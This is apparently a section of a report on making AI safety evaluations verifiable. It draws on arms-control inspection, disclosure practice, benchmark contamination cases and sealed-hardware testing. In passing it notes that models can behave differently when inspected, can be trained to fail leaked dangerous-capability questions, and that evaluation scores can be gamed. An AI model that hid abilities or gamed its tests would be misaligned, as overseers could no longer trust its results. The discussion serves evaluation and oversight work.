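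A right to inspect would still have forced the Soviet Union to either open the laboratory after Sverdlovsk or refuse, and a refusal would have been evidence. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council for blocking verification, even without proof that the state is making weapons. But Baker found that in practice it waits for clearer signs of a serious violation.

### Managed access

Managed access lets a host hide its secrets from inspectors, provided that the inspectors can still verify what they came to verify. For example, soft covers over a missile's warheads let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their shape. Hosts escort the inspectors and check their equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random to inspect instead of showing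 them all. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way.

The duty to offer something in place of what is withheld separates managed access from ordinary secrecy. Under managed access, an AI developer that won't let an outside reviewer copy the transcripts of a biological weapons test might instead let the reviewer read a random sample of them in a secure room. Without such an alternative, the reviewer has to take the developer's word.

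Hosts also need to trust inspectors to keep what they do see confidential. In a report that Baker quotes, the IAEA found no substantiated case since 1970 in which it had leaked confidential information from inspections. The agency was judging its own conduct, but it also reported that no government had complained of a leak.

### A warhead inspection, step by step

Sometimes even a glance or a single measurement would reveal the secret. Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to know that each warhead is real, not a dummy. A radiation detector could help them check, but its full readings would also reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier takes the measurement and shows the inspectors only an agreed answer.

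Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. An inspection using their approach would go like this:

1. The two states agree how closely a warhead must match a reference, allowing for age and differences in manufacture.
2. The inspectors choose a deployed missile at random and watch the owner remove a warhead from it. This warhead becomes the reference. It is probably real, because a state would be taking a great risk if it put dummies on the missiles it relies on.
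3. The device counts gamma rays from the reference warhead, sorts them into 12 energy bands and stores the counts as a template, without showing them to the inspectors.
4. The owner presents a warhead for dismantlement, perhaps inside a container, and the device measures it in the same way. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes a little over two minutes at 2,000 a second.
5. The device compares the two sets of counts. In each band it squares the difference between the new count *M* and the reference count *T*, and divides by *T*. It then adds the 12 results together.
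6. If the total is below the agreed limit, a light indicates a pass. Otherwise, it indicates a fail.

The sum in step 5 is a standard statistical measure, χ² = Σ(*M* − *T*)²/*T*. For example, if the reference gave 100 counts in one band, a new object that gave 110 would add 1 to the total, and one that gave 150 would add 25. Small random differences therefore have little effect on the result, but a single large difference can cause a fail.

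A pass shows that the object matches the reference. It doesn't prove that the reference was genuine, which depends on how the inspectors chose it, or that the state has no undeclared warheads.

Both sides also have to trust the device. The owner must be sure it leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure the owner hasn't rigged the light. The inspectors would like to take the device apart afterwards, but it may still contain the secret template. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that no system had satisfied both sides in thirty years of research. They chose an old computer because its processor has only about 4,200 transistors and nobody making such chips in the 1970s could have planned to rig a warhead inspection. They tested the prototype on laboratory radiation sources, not on a warhead.

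*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no digital electronics. It has about 500 parts, all large enough for inspectors to X-ray or test one by one, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The device sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within time windows that both sides have agreed on. A sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness prevents inspectors from working out the object's design from the counts.

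In a laboratory trial, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a warhead, from plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues left several problems for later, including how to check the detector, cables and neutron source, and how to make sure nobody has swapped a part during shipping. According to Mayhew and colleagues, no treaty has yet used a system that measures warheads this way.

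In AI, sealed hardware could do the same job by running a private test on a private model and releasing only the result. But evaluators have no equivalent of the reference warhead, because a new model can closely resemble one considered safe and still do something dangerous that the older model could not. Evaluators have to set limits on measured properties instead, as some warhead systems do. Mayhew and colleagues explain that in those systems, a narrow range of acceptable readings can reveal too much about the object, while a wide range makes the system easier to fool.

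Even a pass-or-fail answer reveals something, and repeated answers can reveal a lot. Suppose a developer keeps a model's score secret but will say whether it is below a given limit. An evaluator who can choose a new limit for each question can halve the range of possible scores each time, so seven answers are enough to determine a percentage score to within one point. The developer and evaluator therefore need to agree on the limits and the number of questions before the test.

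### Why states refuse inspections

An inspection that can prove compliance may also reveal secrets. According to Daley, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state wants enough access to know whether its rival is cheating, but that access could also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a future war. The two can agree only if the host can tolerate the least access that would satisfy the inspecting side. Information barriers make agreement easier because they let the host prove as much while revealing less.

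In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, rather than technical calculations, about how much doubt and possible spying a government would accept. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

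Daley argues that better technology can make this problem worse. His example is a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Records that show whether a company has complied might also reveal the schedule of its experiments, especially to a rival that uses AI to combine the records with satellite images and hiring data. The company's government would then restrict the records, and the other side would have more doubts and demand more access. Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the host can check exactly what inspectors collected and kept. The argument is plausible, but Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown such a design would work against a hostile state.

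The parties to a safety evaluation have different powers and incentives than states do in arms control. Most evaluators are not a developer's enemies, and a government can require access from a company by law, which it can't do with a foreign state. But states accept inspections partly because they get to inspect the other side. A developer that opens its tests to outsiders gets no similar access in return unless its competitors have to open theirs too. This is a good argument for common rules, because under purely voluntary ones the most open company bears the most risk.

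How much doubt is acceptable also depends on the stakes. Mayhew and colleagues write that hiding 10% of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10% of 100, since a few hidden weapons count for more when everyone else has almost none. They expect inspections to become more intrusive as arsenals shrink. AI evaluations should likewise become more demanding as models become more capable, because a mistake of the same size could do more harm.

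### The Uppsala analyses of inspection data

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held a two-day research event on arms control and AI. Several teams used the centre's database of arms control agreements, which includes 99 verification provisions from 1959 to 2015.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines who carries out inspections under treaties. In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other under 58 of the 61 provisions. In treaties with more members, states inspect each other under 53% of provisions, and an international body inspects under the other 47%. International bodies account for only 21% of all provisions but carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, which take place when one state suspects another. A likely reason is that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

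Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They propose an AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor computing. Unusual activity would automatically trigger an on-site challenge inspection, since states are often unwilling to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing individual laboratories and build an international body over the longer term. The data from Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer little support for that first step, because a company doesn't get to inspect the government in return.

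*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored treaties from 0 to 100 on how intensively they provide for verification. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions. The team thought politics explained these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons did. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand strict inspections because they stood to gain equally from them.

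The team chose the weights behind these scores, giving the most weight to the number of provisions and the depth of access. Its online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. All three analyses describe what treaties contain, so they can't show which provisions detected violations. The data end in 2015, the finding about challenges rests on 13 cases, and the teams disagree on whether the 99 provisions come from 31 treaties or 33. The results usefully describe what states have been willing to sign, but they are only weak evidence about what would work for AI.

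### Counterparts in AI evaluation

Each arms control rule has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Arms control | AI evaluation | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer lists its models and every safety test it ran, including those it dropped | A developer can produce new versions faster than it can update the list |
| Routine inspection | An evaluator repeats some tests and checks a random sample of the records | A warhead can't behave differently because an inspector is there, but a model can |
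| Challenge inspection | An evaluator can demand to test an unlisted model or look into a suspicious result | A model is a file, so a developer can hide it more easily than a factory |
| Monitoring from a distance | Outsiders test the released product through ordinary accounts, and the developer agrees not to block them | They see only the product, with its safeguards on |
| Managed access | A reviewer reads sensitive records in a secure room | Reviewers often need to run new tests as well as read old records |
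| Information barrier | Sealed hardware runs the test and releases an agreed result | Nobody has a reference model that is known to be safe |

Probably the most useful lesson from these fields is that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret facilities because they visited only declared sites. Similarly, an evaluator who tests only the model that a developer submits, however well, learns nothing about a stronger model that the company uses internally, or about a test that the company ran and left out of its report.

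AI models are also much easier to copy and alter than weapons. Moving a missile takes a large vehicle that a satellite might photograph, while a model's weights fit on storage devices that one person can carry. Someone with the weights can train the model further and remove its refusals. A published fingerprint of the tested file would show that a company had changed its model, but not whether the change was trivial or dangerous.

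Safety also has no natural unit. Until it expired in February 2026, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Two competent inspectors should get the same warhead count, but two competent evaluators can get very different scores from one model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly argue that some inspectors only have to find out whether a banned substance is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether an ability is dangerous.

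Andersson Sundén and colleagues also see two practical difficulties. The first is that inspectors at the main international agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The second is that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection procedures for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997.

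*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates how feasible they would be. A public database of news, company announcements and research about AI models rated highly because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports, such as detailed red-teaming results, rated medium because they need companies' cooperation. Lists of all the hardware in a data centre rated low because no international body has the power to demand them. The ratings are Krawec's own judgements.

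The IAEA gets much of its strength from comparing what a state reports with what inspectors measure and with what the agency learns from trade data, satellite images and publications. An AI evaluator could do the same by comparing a developer's safety report with outside test results and with reports of misuse after release. A developer would find it harder to keep a false claim consistent with all of these than to write one misleading report.

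### Security that survives a public design

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protection. Security engineers still follow this rule because designs tend to leak and are hard to replace, and because independent experts can find mistakes in a public design before an attacker does.

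For AI, the rule applies most directly to safeguards. A filter that fails once attackers learn how it works is weak protection, because millions of people can probe it. The rule also suits evaluations. A good test should remain informative when the developer knows its method, marking criteria and pass mark, with only the questions kept secret. If a developer or evaluator wants to hide the whole method, readers can reasonably ask whether the test would still be informative if the method were published. Details that would help someone cause harm, such as a realistic plan for an attack, are a good exception, because keeping them secret protects the public rather than the test.

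However, test questions are a poor substitute for a cryptographic key. An engineer can replace a leaked key in seconds, but experts may need months to write a new set of difficult questions. Developers also can't fix a leaked test once its questions have entered a model's training data.

### Reporting flaws privately, with a deadline

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell the maintainers privately and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The delay gives the maintainers time to fix the flaw before publication can help attackers, and the deadline gives the maintainers a reason not to ignore the report.

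Anthropic used coordinated disclosure in April 2026 to support claims about its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company thought the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports thousands of serious flaws but describes only a few, because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

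Carlini and colleagues therefore published commitments to some of the unpatched flaws. They listed 15 fingerprints of reports and working attacks, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to publish each document once the disclosure process for that flaw was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

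Readers learn very little from a fingerprint until its document appears, since the committed file could be empty, as Anthropic noted. The deadline is also hard to enforce from outside, because readers can't tell whether a document is late unless they know when Anthropic reported the flaw. For a flaw reported on April 7, the day of the announcement, the document would have been due by August 20. Fifteen documents also could not establish a claim about thousands of flaws.

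Anthropic's later public ledger of flaws provides broader evidence. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 94% of them as real. But Anthropic hired those firms, and it sent 3,225 of the reported flaws to maintainers without the firms' review. The patches are stronger evidence because they come from maintainers, who gain nothing by making the model look capable. Only 12% of the reported flaws had known patches, but the rest may still be real, since fixes take time.

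An AI evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards can follow the same procedure with the developer, but the fix is often incomplete. The developer may block one prompt while similar ones still work, and it can't repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded. The same trick may also work on other companies' models, so the evaluator has to decide whom to warn and when.

Evaluation results that a developer keeps private could also become public after a deadline, unless someone gives a good reason to extend it. This would work well for software flaws, which become less useful to attackers as people install the patch, but badly for biological weapons, because a recipe can't be patched and would still be dangerous after 135 days. For tests of such dangers, the developer should have to disclose by the deadline that the test took place, the score and how often the safeguards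 failed, but keep the dangerous details secret.

### Accredited laboratories and public criteria

Buyers of secure chips and software rarely test the products themselves. Many rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard for security testing. A manufacturer names the exact version of a product and lists the security properties it claims. An accredited laboratory, which the manufacturer usually pays, tests those claims by a published method. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate that many other countries accept. The public can read the criteria and a summary of the claims, while the laboratory keeps the manufacturer's design documents confidential.

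Certification can miss serious flaws. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, were generating encryption keys that attackers could break. Laboratories had tested and certified products that used these chips. Infineon had not published its method of generating keys, so outside experts couldn't examine it, and the researchers found the flaw by studying the keys the chips produced. They told the company in February and published their findings in October. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. If Infineon had published its method, outside experts might have found the flaw years earlier.

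An AI version of this system would have accredited evaluators test a named model against published criteria, which is one aim of current proposals for AI auditing. It could borrow a practice from accreditation, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare results. If two evaluators gave the same model very different scores, they would have to find out why before either could certify it.

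The main obstacle is that experts don't yet agree on criteria for AI safety. A laboratory can check whether a chip encrypts data correctly because the standard defines the right output for every input, but nobody can define the right response to every request a general-purpose model might receive. A certificate could still cover a narrower claim, such as a maximum failure rate on a specified kind of attack. Readers would have to look closely at that claim, because a manufacturer can get a certificate even if it claims very little about its product.

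Certificates also go out of date. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product, and an important change requires a new assessment. Chip designs may stay the same for years, but AI developers update their models often. Even a little extra training can affect behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. A certificate for a model should therefore list the changes that would require a new test, and expire after a fixed period.

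## Deciding whether to keep the test questions private

Even evaluators who publish their methods often keep the questions private, so outsiders have to trust a test they can't read. Whether this is justified depends on how quickly the questions would lose their value if published and how much outside checking the secrecy prevents.

### How a public test loses its value

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model has to write a fix that passes checks it cannot see. AI companies routinely quoted their scores when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped quoting its own. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find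 out what they remembered. All three could recite the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. The bug reports and fixes were already on the web, so the models could have learned them without anyone intending it.

Some contamination is much more thorough. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test and their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the official solutions and at least one original typo. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

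The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This method penalises models for memorised questions they may also be able to solve, but it misses memorised questions that they didn't reproduce word for word.

A developer can also raise its score by training on questions similar to those in the test. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles in which a model has to work out the rule behind some coloured grids. The puzzles used for official scores were private, but developers had public ones of much the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on their successor, describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train on the successful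 reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model would have practised nearly every kind of puzzle.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or which colours the numbers stood for. That shows the model had learned from the public puzzles, but not that Google had trained it on imitations.

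Changing the questions slightly can expose this kind of training. MaxxBench contains altered versions of 89 programming tasks from another benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both sets and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered tasks. The alterations may also have made some tasks harder, which would explain part of the drop.

The harm from leaked safety test questions depends on what the test measures, and evaluators have most reason to keep questions private when a leak would make a model look safer than it is. This will happen if the model has memorised the prompts in a test of refusals, or if its developer has trained it to fail leaked questions about a dangerous ability. A model that has memorised questions about dangerous virology will instead look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake.

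A few tests can still work after their questions are published. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ask AI systems to settle 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A computer checks each proof, so the test needs no answer key that could leak. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero. Once someone publishes a proof, though, later models can learn it. Most safety tests can't use this design, because their questions have known answers or need human judgement.

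### How a hidden test leaks

An evaluator who tests a closed model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. ARC Prize calls the questions it uses this way "semi-private". It requires companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some questions may leak over time.

Marking rules can leak too. Terminal-Bench gives a model a task and then runs checks that the model is not shown. One task is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions for this task, it included the four vocal ranges that the checks enforce, although the instructions contained none. An automatic judge found apparent recall of this kind on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the older Kimi K3. Some of these could be good guesses, since choirs have fairly standard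 ranges. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence, because a model kept following a hidden rule after the task was changed to contradict it.

A developer can also benefit from a hidden test without learning any of its contents, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each of which would average 76% over an unlimited supply of similar questions. On a hidden set of 400 questions, luck typically moves a score by about two points. If each version's luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 80% on average. Every score is accurate, but a reader who sees only the best one will overestimate the model by about four points.

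The versions usually differ in ability, so choosing the version with the best score also helps the developer find a better model. The reader can't tell how much of the score comes from improvement and how much from luck without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

Repeated scoring can also reveal answers. If a developer has the questions but not the answers, it can change its answer to one question, submit again and see whether the total rises. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting attempts or reporting only rounded scores.

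### FrontierMath: undisclosed access and wrong answers

When an evaluator hides its questions, outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key, judge whether the questions are relevant, or tell whether one developer has seen more of the test than its competitors. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had problems with both unequal access and errors.

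Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write the problems for FrontierMath and announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed OpenAI's support, but not what OpenAI had received in return. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would get those 50 problems but not their solutions.

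The public therefore did not know about OpenAI's access when it read the o3 score. Most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's contract barred it from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring them.

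OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu described this as only a "verbal agreement" in a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had not finished a hidden set of problems for checking the o3 score. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder quoted him as writing that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test.

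OpenAI staff denied using the problems to develop o3, and none of this shows that they did. Confidence suffered anyway, because readers had taken FrontierMath for an independent test and then learned that the company with the record score owned the questions. Meyer (2025) covered the affair for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Disclosing the ownership plainly in November would probably have done much less damage.

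The errors took longer to emerge. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the final count in June, reported on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, it had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. The public had been able to read only 12 of the original 350 problems.

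Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited were seriously flawed, often because the checks rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had chosen those 138 because o3 did not consistently solve them, so the share in the full set is probably lower. But anyone could have done that audit, whereas auditing FrontierMath required access to its private questions. In a test of dangerous abilities, checks that reject correct answers make a capable model look safer than it is.

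### The leaderboard disputes of 2025

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to steal. Visitors type in a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. There were still two disputes in April 2025 over the models developers had submitted.

The first concerned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta entered a version that did well but was not the one it released to the public. LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the released version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude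 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who had used the first rating to choose a model had been misled about what they would get.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 over the same three months. The public did not see the scores of versions the companies chose not to release. Singh and colleagues also thought that smaller developers had not known they could do the same. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena ran the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on it.

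To show how much luck could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can keep the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise.

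LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated boost of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and the result depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the boost fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The boost would remain on a fixed hidden test, which gets no new questions.

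Private testing also gives developers more of the prompts that visitors type in. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received 30%. In their experiment, training a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena noted that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the real site could differ.

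### Publishing a random sample

The first remedy for a hidden test is to publish part of it. An evaluator with 800 questions could publish 400 chosen at random and keep the rest private. Outsiders can check the public half for errors and relevance, and because the choice was random, their findings are a good guide to the private half.

The evaluator can also compare a model's scores on the two halves. Suppose the model gets 84% on the 400 public questions and 76% on the 400 private ones. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck, is √(0.84 × 0.16/400 + 0.76 × 0.24/400), or about 2.8 points. The 8-point gap is nearly three times that. If the model had no real advantage on the public questions, a gap this big in either direction would occur only about once in 220 tests, so contamination is a much more likely explanation than luck.

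This reasoning requires both sets to be drawn at random from one pool. If the evaluator had published its easiest questions, a model that had seen none of them could also score 84% and 76%. With a random split, the sets differ in difficulty only by chance, which the standard error accounts for. The evaluator can also check the split by testing a model that finished training before the questions were published. That model should score about equally well on both sets.

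A small gap between public and private scores is weaker evidence than a large one, because training on similar questions raises both scores, and so does a leak of the private half. ARC Prize therefore treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that its semi-private puzzles have leaked. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, 47 model configurations had nearly the same estimated ability on the public and private questions. That is good evidence that they had not simply memorised the public ones, but they could still have been trained on similar tasks.

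If every question is already public, an evaluator can write new ones in the same style. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes a 2024 study that did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy fell by up to 13% for some model families. The new questions have to closely match the old ones in difficulty, or the comparison has the same flaw as an uneven split.

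ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal, has three sets of games:

| Set | Games | Use | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people the format | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official scores for leading models | Companies' servers, during a test |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition | A few trusted partners |

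The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so that training on imitations of the public games would help less. As a result, a gap between the public and private scores is weak evidence of contamination. It is also unclear which score should be higher, since the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two scores, compared with 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, whose sets are closer in difficulty. ARC Prize publishes only overall scores for the private games, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page.

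Other benchmarks publish too little for a useful comparison of public and private scores. FrontierMath still has only 12 public problems, so a score near 50% on them has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, comes with public examples that are not part of the live test, so they show the format but can't reveal contamination. An evaluator with enough questions should randomly split one pool into public and private sets to detect memorising, and keep a separate hidden set of unfamiliar tasks to detect training towards the test.

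### Fixing the hidden set and recording its use

Readers also need to know that the evaluator chose the public sample at random. The evaluator can show this by publishing a separate commitment to each of the 800 questions and its answer, then using a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a lottery draw on a date announced in advance, to choose which 400 to reveal. If it later corrects an answer, it should publish a new commitment and the reason for the change, and keep the old one.

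A commitment does not show who has seen the questions, so the evaluator should also keep a public record of access. The record should name everyone outside its staff who has had the questions or answers, including funders, and give the dates and terms. For FrontierMath, one line about OpenAI's ownership and access would have been enough. An evaluator has to secure the right to publish that line before it signs a contract, because the funder can refuse afterwards.

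The record should also list every run of the test, with the model version and the score. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish all scores permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. Developers may not want to reveal the scores of unreleased models, and LMArena's policy is to publish results only for public ones. Publishing the number of versions tested would be a reasonable compromise, since readers could then estimate how much of the best score might be luck.

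ARC Prize already follows part of this approach. It names its donors, doesn't let them delay results, and publishes the score of an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release. That deadline doesn't cover a version that its developer never releases.

An evaluator's records cannot show what a developer did with test questions it already had. To find out, outsiders would need to know what was in the training data, and the Transparency Index found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between that data and its tests.

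### Reviewing hidden questions and releasing old ones

Independent experts can check a random sample of the hidden questions in confidence. They should work out their own answers before looking at the key, and judge whether each question measures the ability in the safety claim. A random sample of 20 problems from the original FrontierMath would have contained about eight faulty ones on average, and the chance of it containing none was roughly 1 in 50,000. Recognising the faults would have taken a lot of expert time, though, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

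A panel of three professors reviews ARC Prize's policy and methods, but not every result. To check the games, ARC Prize has ten members of the public try each one, and uses a game only if at least two of them finish it. This shows that people can solve the hidden games, but not that the games measure what ARC Prize wants to measure.

Finally, the evaluator can retire questions and publish them. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, does this after a single use. For its October test, mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published. Five AI systems each had 24 hours to work on them, and the best solved nine. About 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On October 14, less than two weeks after testing began, the project published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the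 costs and the logs. Anyone can now look for an unfair grade or an earlier proof that a model might have copied.

Publishing all the questions after each test is very open, but it requires new questions every time, and a test of ten questions gives only a rough score. An evaluator with a larger set could replace a random quarter of its questions each year and publish the old ones with every score that depended on them. Readers would find some mistakes too late to affect a model's release, but the evaluator could still correct the scores and improve the remaining questions.

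Some questions about biological weapons will never be safe to publish. For those, the evaluator can still release the scores and let cleared reviewers compare the full retired questions with the original fingerprints.

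## Proving a result without revealing the model or the test

An evaluator who sends hidden questions to a developer's servers has to trust the developer not to keep them, and a developer who hands over its model has to trust the evaluator not to copy it. Two kinds of technology let them run a test with much less trust and give outsiders a result they can check. One is sealed hardware, which plays roughly the same role as an information barrier in a warhead inspection. The other is a mathematical proof that the developer calculated the model's answers correctly.

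### How sealed hardware shows what it ran

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the environment starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the environment holds in memory. A cloud company that inspected this memory on its own machine would find only scrambled data.

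The chip also takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list. The signed list is called an attestation. Before sending a secret to the environment, a user compares the fingerprints with those of software that the user, or someone the user trusts, has inspected. This works best if the source code is public and always compiles into exactly the same file. Otherwise the user knows the environment is running a fixed program, but not which one.

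The seal does not protect the test questions if the program inside copies them and sends them to the developer. Both parties therefore need to know what the program does before they use it.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use this hardware for safety tests. An auditor has a private test, and a developer has a private model. The protocol goes like this:

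1. The auditor agrees the questions and the test program with a regulator.
2. A sealed environment starts, creates a pair of encryption keys, and issues an attestation that covers its software and its public key. The developer and the auditor both check the attestation.
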